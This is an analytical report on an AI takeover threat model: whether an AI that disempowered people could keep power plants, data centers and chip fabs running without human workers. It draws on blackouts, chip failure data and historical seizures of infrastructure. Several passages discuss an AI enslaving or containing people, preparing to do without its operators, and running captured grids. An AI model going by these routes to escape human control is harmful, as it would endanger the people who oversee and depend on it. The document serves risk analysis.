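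Much of the disagreement with AI Impacts is about whether an AI would have to take over the existing supply chain, with all its companies and their unwritten know-how, as AI Impacts assumes. If there is a much shorter route from raw materials to computers, the AI would not need most of that know-how or the people who have it. But nobody has shown that such a route exists, and fast thinking only partly makes up for slow experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a chemist still has to wait for the same reaction to finish. The comparison with the savannah is also less encouraging for the AI than it first appears, since people took many thousands of years to get from there to the first chip fab.

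Another entry, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, claims more broadly that people would only slow a superintelligence down, even in building a power plant. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person and an AI together play chess better than a person alone but worse than an AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. Both examples involve mental work, but building a power plant also involves pouring concrete and hanging cable. The claim may well be true of a superintelligence with good robots, but one without robots would still need human builders.

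### What the argument would protect

If the argument is sound, an AI has a reason to protect its operators for as long as it depends on them, even from dangers it did not cause, such as a war or a pandemic. A cautious AI might also protect people whose work seems unimportant, because nobody fully understands which small suppliers the chip industry depends on.

The argument concerns only the killing of all humans, and people could lose a great deal without dying out. The essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, defines defeat as a state in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". An AI that needs workers has a reason not to kill everyone, but it may still have a motive to enslave or contain them. A government could also lose control of its power stations to an AI that kept the staff on.

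Being useful does not ensure good treatment either. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* by comparing chickens to people whom an AI might value for some quality, such as their symmetry. People have no more efficient way to get eggs than from hens, and they turned to factory farming because harsh conditions were the cheapest. Farmers also bred chickens to suit their purposes, and some modern birds grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. The comparison fits skilled engineers less well, since they can hide bad work from a supervisor.

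The number of people with this protection might also be small. Lee guesses that an AI civilization would need tens of millions of people, which would leave out nearly everyone. A reader's response to the essay *Living with AGI* discusses a still smaller group of human caretakers, whom an AI keeps in reserve in case a catastrophe disables its machines. The reader found even this surprisingly inefficient for a superintelligence, which might design a better backup. However, people work differently from computers, so a fault that stopped every machine might leave them unharmed. That is a reason to keep some people, but it doesn't protect any particular person.

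An AI's need for people protects them only until it has a substitute it trusts. The research organization RAND treated this need as an obstacle that an AI might overcome. According to the technology news site The Sociable, a RAND report on extinction listed four things an AI would need to pose a true extinction threat. One was the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. The others were the aim of causing extinction, access to key physical systems through their computer controls, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection.

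The Existential Risk Observatory responded in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not need to hurry. Once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it, and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. If that is right, needing human maintainers would delay extinction but not prevent it. The delay would help if people could use it to regain control, but the AI would have strong reason to stop them.

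The outcome after that would depend on whether the AI cared about people at all. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth because it could use the energy and materials for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares use cattle as an example of what happens when something is no longer useful. People keep cattle because they have no cheaper way to make beef, and several startups are trying to make it without the animal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be far fewer cows if people no longer needed them for meat and milk.

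## How long power, data centers and chip fabs would run without people

Nobody has ever tested how long a national grid or a chip fab would run unattended, so the evidence comes from accidents, a few trials on small systems, and engineers' estimates. The answer also depends on which workers are missing. If everyone left at once, there would be no control-room operators or repair crews. If an AI agent could already do the control-room work, only the manual work would go undone, and much of the equipment would run for longer.

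### Power plants and their fuel

A reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, asked how long the electricity would stay on if zombies overran North America. Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms, answered in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* The figures are informed guesses from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity.

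| Type of plant | What would probably stop it | Estimated running time with no staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Coal stops reaching the burners, or nobody answers an alarm | Many plants shut down within 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas | The pipeline loses pressure | 1 to 3 days, perhaps less |
| Nuclear | A fault that requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | An equipment failure | Days or weeks |

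Coal plants would not run long without people, even though the pile outside holds enough fuel for 45 to 60 days. Someone has to push the coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer, and the bunkers that feed the burners hold only 8 to 24 hours' worth at full output. Control-room staff also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Software could answer many of those alarms, but it could not drive an ordinary bulldozer.

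Gas plants, by contrast, need little attention, but most store little or no fuel. Una had worked at a plant with simple gas turbines that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, while the operators did little except lower the output at night and raise it in the morning. Unlike most of the figures in the table, this one comes from observation, but people elsewhere were maintaining the pressure in the pipeline.

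A nuclear reactor can run for about 500 days between refuelings, so fuel would not be the first thing to stop it. A hydroelectric dam's reservoir often holds weeks or months of water, and rain refills it.

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because when one plant shuts down, the others have to replace the power it supplied. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within a day. A few rural areas near dams might keep their power.

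Power plants would run much longer with preparation. If staff numbers fell gradually, the remaining operators could cut off some customers, split the grid into separate islands and switch off non-critical alarms. Una thought that nuclear plants could then run for a year or more, and dams until an essential part wore out. An AI agent that planned to do without its operators could make the same preparations, although in Una's scenario some staff keep working throughout.

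Solar farms hardly figured in these estimates because they were still rare. They need no fuel deliveries, and their panels typically lose only about half a percent of their output each year. The inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses, often need replacing after 10 to 15 years. A solar farm with batteries, designed to run separately from the grid, could therefore plausibly supply power for years without people. Most solar farms are not designed that way. Their inverters follow a voltage that other plants keep steady, and they disconnect when it strays too far.

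### What control-room staff do

Automatic controls make the fastest adjustments to balance a grid's supply and demand, while people plan ahead and deal with unusual problems. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this work at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. Operators can reroute power by changing which lines are connected, alter the output of power plants, use batteries, or reduce consumption by a few percent. They mostly search for a solution by hand, guided by experience, and check it in a simulation before acting. An operator who moves to a different part of the grid can need months of training.

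Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take hours, so grid operators have to act before problems happen. Marot and colleagues wanted an AI assistant to help with this but rejected a fully autonomous grid. They argued that such a critical system needs coordination, accountability and explanations that only people could reasonably provide at the time. They also worried that staff who relied on an assistant would gradually lose their skills and be unable to cope when it failed.

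Later designs also left the decisions to people. According to Freethink's *Should we turn the electricity grid over to AI?*, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed eGridGPT, which analyzes data, simulates scenarios and suggests what to do. Its lead engineer, Seong Choi, said accuracy was still a significant challenge, especially for winning operators' trust.

Some of these reasons for keeping people in the control room would not matter to an AI agent that had taken over a grid, because it would not have to answer to a regulator or win anyone's trust. The remaining question would be whether it could do the operators' work.

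Control room staff are also a small part of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly 10,000 people in the United States dispatch power, while about 120,000 install and repair power lines. The equipment that line workers maintain includes 70,000 substations, 5.5 million miles of local distribution lines and 180 million power poles, according to a 2024 Department of Energy report quoted by Freethink. If a pole lasts 50 years on average, crews have to replace 3.6 million a year, or nearly 10,000 a day.

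AI can make repair crews more productive. Argonne National Laboratory developed a model that predicts equipment failures. In tests on solar inverters, researchers found that it could cut unnecessary crew visits by two-thirds, though crews would still have to make the necessary ones.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave power companies a reason to ask how many absences they could tolerate. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives examples of staff losses that led plants to house essential workers on site, such as losing 40 percent of control-room operators or 20 percent of the teams that maintain instruments and controls. Companies chose these thresholds as precautions, so they don't show where a plant would fail. E&E News' *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* reported a warning from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, that severe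 staff losses could make it impossible to supply customers safely. NERC had not found any specific threat to the grid at that point.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The official investigation describes in unusual detail what machines did automatically and what people had to do afterwards.

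The central problem was rising voltage, which caused solar and wind farms to disconnect. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the investigation, the collapse took less than 90 seconds. Automatic systems cut off customers to reduce demand, as designed, but they mainly guard against a shortage of generation and could not stop the voltage from rising.

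Human operators were too slow at this stage. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected. Staff switched these reactors by hand, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. Minutes earlier, they had also arranged for a gas plant in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but the fastest one available needed an hour and a half.

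The investigators recommended automatic switching for the reactors. An AI agent in the control room might have done better than the staff during those 90 seconds, and so might a much simpler automatic control.

To restart, most power plants need outside electricity to run their pumps and controls. Restoring a dead grid therefore requires either power from a neighboring grid or a plant capable of a black start, which means starting without outside power. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this. Operators connect the black-start plant to a small area, then add other plants and customers gradually, keeping supply and demand balanced. They join these separate areas, called islands, once each is stable. If operators add too much demand or generation at once, an island can collapse and they have to begin again.

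Spain received power from France 11 minutes after the blackout and from Morocco after about half an hour, according to the chronology from ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal at first had to rely on two black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid. Both failed in their early attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain supplied more power at 18:36. In Spain, attempts to restart isolated sections of the grid failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas.

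Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 percent of demand.

The country's nuclear plants show the same contrast between automatic shutdown and manual recovery. The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), from Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, covers seven reactors. The four that were running all shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators started at every site to power the safety systems, and when one failed to start at the Trillo plant, another took over automatically. Restoring outside power took 5 to 15 hours. Staff often had to repeat steps because their procedures were written for a local failure with a working grid nearby. At Trillo, one outside supply came back and failed four times before it stayed on.

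The restart consists largely of remote switching and coordination, so an AI agent could in principle take over much of it. But the restart also depended on communications that had lost power. Power Magazine reports that voice systems failed at power plants and local distribution companies, and the investigators recommended that key sites keep at least 24 hours of independent communications. The essay *The consequences of large scale blackouts* points out that the grid and the telephone network depend on each other, which makes both harder to restart. An agent would also depend on data centers that were running on backup power.

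Some faults also need people on site to fix them. One line between Spain and Portugal stayed out of service for about five hours that night because a substation switch malfunctioned. The blackout was a fairly easy test of this kind of repair, since it left most equipment undamaged. If a storm had brought down lines, crews would have had to work in the field before any restart could finish.

### Data centers

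Data centers employ few people for their size. In 2024, the audit commission of the legislature in Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, found that a typical large building had about 50 full-time workers. Construction takes around 1,500 at its peak. The permanent staff operate and maintain the site, though software already moves computing jobs off faulty machines.

If the grid failed, batteries would power a typical data center for a few minutes while its diesel generators started. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages. Without those deliveries, a data center that depends on the grid would stop soon after the grid did, even if its chips still worked.

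A loss of cooling would stop the chips even sooner. Cruzes notes that power, cooling and water use have become tightly linked as designers pack more chips into each rack. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts and nothing removes heat from the 200 liters of water circulating through it, the water warms by about 7 degrees Celsius a minute. Within minutes, the chips would slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. Real sites have spare pumps and more water, so a single fault seldom has this effect. Without repairs, though, the spares would fail one by one, coolant would leak, and filters would clog.

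#### How long the chips would last

The best-known public figures on chip failure come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on how it trained a large language model. Training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in their high-speed memory caused another 72.

Together that makes 220 failures, or 1.34 percent of the chips in 54 days. Over a full year, the same rate comes to

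1.34% × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%.

If 9 percent of the surviving chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is 0.91 to the power of t. That share falls to one half after just over seven years. The table also shows what happens if the true failure rate is half or double that.

| Years without repair | 4.5% fail each year | 9% fail each year | 18% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
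| 1 | 96% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 79% | 62% | 37% |
| 7 | 72% | 52% | 25% |
| 20 | 40% | 15% | 2% |

The 9 percent figure might be too high, because it counts interruptions, and some of the accelerators probably worked again after a reset. Training also keeps chips under heavy load, and an AI agent trying to preserve them could run them more gently. But the calculation assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is unlikely over 20 years because solder joints crack and other components age.

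If 9 percent of the working chips failed each year, between 52 and 62 percent would still work after five to seven years, the lifespan AI Impacts gives them. At that rate, an AI that could manage on 1 percent of its original chips would have enough working chips for about 49 years, though the failure rate is very unlikely to stay steady for that long.

Servers need attention more often than the individual chips in them. Accelerators usually sit eight to a server, so if 9 percent fail each year, only 47 percent of servers would still have all eight working after one year. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, published a few months after the Llama paper, Meta researchers reported failures of all kinds on two clusters with older A100 chips. One cluster had about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other about 2.3, or roughly one to two and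 a half failures per server each year. Many were not permanent, but each took a server out of use until software or a technician dealt with it.

How much a failure matters depends on what the AI is doing. Training uses thousands of accelerators as a single machine, so one fault can halt the whole run. Meta's team reported that automation handled nearly all of its interruptions, and that people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. This worked because the software could restart from a saved copy on healthy machines, but the supply of those would shrink if nobody replaced the faulty ones. An AI that ran as many separate copies, each on one or a few servers, could keep working with most of the building's servers down. It would still need the network to reach anything outside, and network switches and optical connectors also age.

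#### A sealed data center on the seabed

Microsoft has tested how servers run when nobody can reach them. In 2018, in an experiment called Project Natick, the company lowered a sealed steel cylinder of servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. It had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than air does. Seawater cooled the servers, and a cable from the shore supplied power and data. Engineers raised the cylinder in 2020, after just over two years.

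Six of the 855 servers (0.7 percent) had failed. In a comparison group on land, 8 of 135 (5.9 percent) failed, about eight times the rate. Microsoft attributed the difference to reduced corrosion in nitrogen and to the absence of people who might bump the equipment. The ratio is rough because so few servers failed, but the result suggests that a technician's presence can do some harm as well as good.

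Natick is the strongest evidence that computers can run for years without hands-on maintenance. It did not test whether a whole data center could, because people on land still supplied the electricity and maintained the cable. Its servers were also ordinary for their time and produced much less heat than racks of modern AI accelerators. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the project.

An AI agent could apply the same approach by building in spares, sealing the machines against dust and moisture, and abandoning each part as it fails. Robots could make repairs, but they have mostly done narrow tasks. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has used robots to swap failed hard disks, and Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that handle and clean optical cable connectors. Jobs such as draining a leaking coolant loop or finding a loose cable behind a crowded rack are harder because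 each fault looks a little different.

### Chip fabs

Modern chip fabs employ thousands of people, even though they look more automated than power plants. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, software routes each box, and few people need to touch a wafer. Still, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2024 that its first three fabs in Arizona would create about 6,000 direct jobs.

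Much of the work is on the machines. Technicians clean the chambers where gases react, replace worn parts and run test wafers before production resumes. Process engineers look for the causes of defects. Engineers from the equipment makers handle the hardest repairs, and some work permanently at customers' fabs.

If a fab has 1,000 machines and each needs hands-on work once a month, technicians have to complete about 33 jobs a day. If they all left, roughly a fifth of the machines would be waiting for work within a week. Output could fall by more than a fifth, because each wafer has to pass through many kinds of machine and the fab may have only a few of some kinds. The fab couldn't finish any wafers once all its machines of one kind had stopped.

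An advanced chip takes around three months to make, so a wafer that entered the fab on the day the staff left would almost certainly never become a working chip. The fab might keep moving wafers for days, but its useful output would probably fall quickly. This is an estimate, since no company has tried to run an advanced fab without staff.

Fabs would also run short of supplies. They use very pure water, specialized gases, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns. Photoresist usually lasts only months, even in cold storage, so an AI could not stockpile it for years. Fab machines also need replacement parts that only their makers produce.

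Fabs tolerate power failures badly. In June 2019, an outage of about 13 minutes hit the memory-chip fabs at Yokkaichi in Japan, which Toshiba Memory ran with Western Digital. Production took until about the middle of July to return to normal, even with a full staff. An outage often ruins wafers that are partway through a step, and technicians have to check and recalibrate the machines before restarting them. Without people, the grid would probably have such an outage, and a fab with no staff would probably not recover from the first one.

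### Know-how that nobody has written down

Chipmaking also depends on tacit knowledge, which AI Impacts argues engineers pass on largely through apprenticeship and experience. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy supports this view. For years, the company built each new fab to match an existing one as closely as possible, including details that had no known effect on the chips, which suggests that it did not fully understand which details mattered.

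TSMC had the same problem when it built its Arizona fab. In 2023 it postponed the start of production, blamed a shortage of workers with the right skills, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment. The company also had disputes with local unions, so tacit knowledge was not the only possible cause of the delay. Installing machines in an unfinished building is also different from running them.

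By late 2024, early production in Arizona reportedly had yields (the share of chips that work) at least as good as those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Experienced people had transferred the skill in a few years, which weakens the idea that such knowledge is nearly impossible to move. An AI system could also study sensor records from every machine at once, which no apprentice can do.

The sensor records would leave out some of what technicians know. A technician may notice an odd smell, a vibration or a bolt that turns too easily, and fix the problem without recording why. An AI could collect more of this knowledge if companies put cameras and microphones on their technicians, but the technicians would have to keep working while it learned. If they left first, it would have to rediscover the missing details by trial and error while the machines were breaking down.

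### Roads and mines

Roads would last longest. A sound road surface typically goes 10 to 20 years between major repairs, and trucks can still use a road in poor condition if they drive slowly. Bridges and tunnels are more vulnerable. Road repair still depends heavily on crews, though one person with a machine can do much of it.

Mines vary much more in how automated they are. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, and staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, oversee them. Its trains in the region also run without drivers. People still maintain the vehicles and do much of the work of preparing explosives. Smaller mines, including those that supply rare materials, often have less reason to pay for automation.

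An unattended mine can also become harder to reopen. Many pits and tunnels lie below the water table, and pumps keep them dry. If the pumps lost power, the mine would begin to flood while the trucks above it still worked.

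## What happened when infrastructure was seized and its operators resisted

Estimates of how long a grid or a fab would run unattended assume that the workers disappear. But when someone seizes infrastructure, the workers are usually still nearby. They may refuse to work, sabotage the equipment, leave, or carry on under threat. Governments have captured infrastructure (gained effective control of it against the will of those who controlled it) often enough to show how each response can turn out.

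### The Ruhr, 1923

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, the center of German coal and steel production, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations for the First World War. The first 60,000 troops arrived on 11 January, and the force later grew to 100,000. Seventy-two experts, most of them engineers, came to oversee the mines and factories. The French planned to have the Germans who already worked there keep running them.

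In the first days of the 1923 occupation, most of the Ruhr's mining companies offered to keep delivering coal if the French paid for it, but Germany's coal commissioner overruled them, according to the historian Conan Fischer in *Arbeitgeber, Arbeitnehmer und das Scheitern des passiven Widerstands 1923 im Ruhrgebiet*. On 13 January, the German parliament voted 283 to 12 for passive resistance.

A week later French soldiers arrested five coal owners for refusing to deliver coal. In response, 75,000 mine and steel mill workers went on strike, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley from French and Belgian invasion*. Railway workers pulled up rails and blocked lines with lumber and idle wagons. In some places they also took down the signs from stations and signal boxes, which made the network harder for strangers to run. The syndicate that sold the region's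 coal moved its head office out of the occupied zone and took its operating plans with it.

The French brought in their own railwaymen, but far too few. *French Staff Too Small* (Evening Post, 1923), a British correspondent's report, put their number at 3,500 at the end of January, about 5 percent of the 70,000 skilled men needed in an area with 700 stations. Many trains had derailed. In March the occupiers set up their own railway administration for all the occupied territories, with some 15,000 employees on a network that had employed 170,000. A journey from Trier to Koblenz, little more than 100 kilometers, took two or three days.

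Service improved over the following months, and some coal and coke had begun to reach France by April. In July the French minister in charge of the civilian side of the occupation told his cabinet that the trains were getting steadily better and that resistance was weakening, according to the newspaper report *Ruhr Resistance*. He was reporting on his own work, but German officials were becoming discouraged. Fischer quotes Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, as saying in August that the united front was full of holes.

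Coercion was severe but did little to get the trains running. The French authorities imposed between 120,000 and 150,000 sentences on people who resisted, most of them deportations from the region. Deporting a signalman also removed someone who knew how to work the signals. The *Amtsblatt der Reichsbahndirektion, Karlsruhe* (1923) printed for railway staff an appeal in which the German president counted more than 180,000 people driven from their homes, including children.

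The resistance ended because Germany could not afford it. The government printed money to pay between 60 and 100 percent of wages in the Ruhr. At the start of 1923 a US dollar cost 17,000 marks, and at the worst point of the inflation it cost 4.2 trillion. A new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off passive resistance on 26 September. In November the mine owners signed delivery agreements with the occupiers.

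Fischer concludes in 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) that France gained little materially from the occupation, despite its apparent victory. France's finances were deteriorating, and it had to turn to Britain and the United States for help. They favored a settlement that lowered reparations payments and required France to leave the Ruhr. The last troops left in August 1925.

### The Suez Canal in 1956 and air traffic control in 1981

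On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly British and French. About two-thirds of the oil Europe consumed came through the canal. Every large ship needed a pilot, an experienced mariner who came aboard and guided it along the narrow channel. The company had just over 200 pilots, and only about 40 of them were Egyptian.

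Egypt's nationalization law ordered employees to stay at their posts and threatened those who left with prison. The government later let them go, which was probably wise, since a resentful pilot could have blocked the canal by running one ship aground. On the night of 14 September, most of the foreign pilots walked out together, with the company's encouragement. British and French officials expected traffic to break down, which would have strengthened their case for putting the canal under international control.

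The Suez Canal kept running. The remaining pilots, mostly Egyptians and Greeks, worked extra shifts. Egypt had spent the summer recruiting, and replacements came from its navy and from countries including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and West Germany. The new canal authority reported about 250 passages in the first week. In 1955 the canal had handled 14,666 ships, or roughly 280 a week, so the new staff were managing about nine-tenths of normal traffic.

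The company had overestimated how hard its pilots were to replace. The canal has no locks, and much of a pilot's skill is general seamanship, which thousands of ships' officers already had. Newcomers lacked local knowledge of currents, bends and the behavior of large hulls in shallow water, but the Egyptian pilots could teach them that on the job. If the Egyptian pilots had left too, Egypt would have had nobody to train the recruits.

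The canal did close a few weeks later, for a reason unrelated to who staffed it. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October, and the Egyptians blocked the channel by sinking ships in it. Traffic resumed in April 1957, after a United Nations salvage fleet had cleared the wrecks.

A strike in the United States in 1981 had a similar result, although the operators faced their own employer. About 13,000 federal air traffic controllers stopped work on 3 August. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. The Federal Aviation Administration staffed the towers with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike, and several hundred controllers from the military. It also reduced the work by cutting flights at the busiest airports. Airline pilots could have grounded the system by refusing to fly, but they kept working. Rebuilding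 the workforce took years, but the government never had to rehire the strikers.

### Coal, oil and the places where workers can stop the flow

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers an unusual power to disrupt the economy, and that they used it to win the right to vote, unions and welfare states in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

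The argument rests on how coal was mined and moved. Large numbers of miners dug it underground, in small groups that supervisors could rarely watch. It then traveled by rail along a few main routes, so a limited number of railwaymen, dockers and stokers handled most of a country's energy. A strike at any of these points could stop factories and power plants far away. The Ruhr in 1923 fits this description closely, since miners and railwaymen controlled the source of the coal and the only practical way to ship it out.

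Oil comes to the surface partly under its own pressure, and it takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. Those workers are above ground, where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replace much of the labor on railways. Oil is also light enough to ship across oceans cheaply, so if a strike closes one port, a company can send its tankers to another. In Mitchell's account, the oil network came to resemble an electrical grid, in which the flow can switch paths to get around a break.

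When the Suez Canal closed, tankers went around Africa, and the United States sent more of its own oil to Europe. The detour took so long that Britain and France had to ration gasoline, but neither ran out.

Iran is the most awkward case for the theory that oil's physical properties leave its workers weak. Oil workers there went on strike in the autumn of 1978, during the revolution against the shah. The government put soldiers in the oilfields and forced many strikers back to work in November, but they walked out again in December. Production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 1 million, and the shah left the country in January. *Linkages of Oil and Politics* (2019), by the historian Peyman Jafari, examines these strikes and disputes the theory. Workers' organization and a wider revolt can matter as much as the number of pipelines.

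A weaker version of Mitchell's point still holds. How much operators can disrupt depends on whether supplies can be rerouted around them. Strikers in Iran stopped the country's oil, and prices rose sharply elsewhere, but importers could still buy from other producers. Similarly, the operators of a single data center have little power over an AI agent that can move its work to another site. The few companies that make essential equipment for chip fabs are more like the Ruhr's railway junctions, because every advanced chip depends on them.

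### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022

Operators who walk out of a nuclear plant endanger themselves and their neighbors. On 4 March 2022, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, with six reactors and a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts. The Ukrainian staff kept running the plant. Within days the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, including technical decisions about the reactors.

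Miners in the Ruhr could stop digging without putting their families at risk of an accident, but at Zaporizhzhia someone has to keep the nuclear fuel cool, and most of the workers lived nearby in Enerhodar. The occupiers could therefore pressure the staff even without explicit threats, though they made threats too. In autumn 2022 they detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, who was freed after a few days and did not return to the job.

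Russia then set up a company to run the plant and pressed the workers to sign contracts with it. From 1 February 2024, Russia barred from the plant anyone who still worked for Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator. The IAEA reported at the time that the plant had about 4,500 employees, down from around 11,500 before the war. These employees were a mix of former Energoatom workers who had accepted Russian contracts and people sent from Russia.

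The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could manage with so few staff partly because it generates no electricity. All six reactors have been shut down since September 2022, and a reactor in cold shutdown needs much less attention than one at full power. But the plant still needs outside power for its cooling pumps, and that supply has been its greatest weakness under occupation, as another outage showed in late 2026.

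At 05:28 on 25 November, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), four of the 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically, and staff later stopped two of them to save fuel. Staff also turned off the site's heating and shut down the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to run the pumps only occasionally as the coolant warmed. It was the 28th time since the war began that the plant had relied on its diesel generators.

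The damaged line connects the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to the Ukrainian grid, so the Russian occupiers depend on Ukraine's electricity to keep the reactors safe. Although Russia controlled the site, repair crews could reach the damage only if both armies stopped firing. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reported the next day that the IAEA was trying to arrange a truce around the plant. The agency estimated that two generators could run for more than ten days on the stored fuel. The outage lasted eleven days, until a local ceasefire let crews restore the connection in early December, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

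The staff are also in physical danger. The IAEA reported that drones killed one worker from the nuclear plant and one from a nearby thermal power station on 9 November. By then, the IAEA had listed three deaths among the nuclear plant's staff since 29 October, one of them alleged only by Russian officials (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*). Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, blamed Ukraine for the 9 November attack, but the IAEA did not name an attacker.

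Coercing and replacing staff has kept the plant from a major accident for more than four years, but it has not produced any power for Russia since the reactors shut down. The staff are not solely responsible for the lack of power, because the front line, the damaged power lines and the loss of the reservoir that supplied cooling water would have made a restart difficult even with the original workforce. Russia nevertheless confirmed in 2025 that it wants Rosatom to run the plant in the long term.

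Russia could also send people who already knew the reactors, which few captors can do. The reactors are VVERs, a Soviet design that Rosatom operates at home. An occupier without VVERs of its own would have depended much more heavily on the Ukrainians.

### Whether a captor could run a chip fab

Nobody has yet tried to capture an advanced chip fab. An attempt is most likely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where TSMC has its most advanced fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable. His reason would apply even if TSMC's engineers kept working. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC chairman on Chinese invasion of Taiwan* quotes him as saying that a fab relies on a "real-time connection to the outside world" for materials, chemicals, spare parts and the software that diagnoses faults.

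Liu wanted China to believe this. In the same interview, he said a halt would cause economic turmoil in China by cutting off its most advanced components, "so people will think twice" (Taipei Times, 2022). Because he hoped to deter an invasion, he had reason to exaggerate how fragile his factories are. But fabs do depend on outside suppliers, since they cannot make their own photoresist or replacement parts.

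An outside company may also be able to switch off the chipmaking machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, have ways to disable them if China invades Taiwan (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). The report relied on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. According to a fuller version in the Taipei Times (2024), ASML assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to judge the risk.

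The shut-off applies to machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, each about the size of a city bus and priced at more than 200 million euros. How the shut-off works is not public. A captor might try to block the signal by first disconnecting the machines from the internet, but they would still need maintenance. Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves, so a captor who had persuaded or forced TSMC's technicians to stay could perhaps keep the machines running longer, but would still have no source of new parts.

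Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that chip fabs are harder for an invader to use than oil, gas or farmland because they depend on foreign suppliers. Japan captured the Indonesian oilfields in the Second World War and got oil from them. A captured fab would lack machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they reason, China would have more reason to invade, because it could take the factories and run them. In their view, the foreign suppliers protect Taiwan more than the factories do.

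The contrast between oil and chips is slightly overstated, because captured oilfields also need pumps, spare parts and skilled crews. But a pump is much easier to replace than a lithography machine that only one company makes.

Withdrawing support can also backfire, because it gives the captor a reason to learn to maintain the equipment. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues this of older ASML machines that Chinese fabs bought legally, and estimates that about 350 are in operation in China. A bill before the US Senate in November 2026 would stop ASML from servicing them. The engineer expects this to help Chinese chipmaking rather than hold it back, as the bill's supporters expect, because Chinese firms would then be free to service the machines themselves, copy the parts and collect operating data that even the fabs cannot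 see today.

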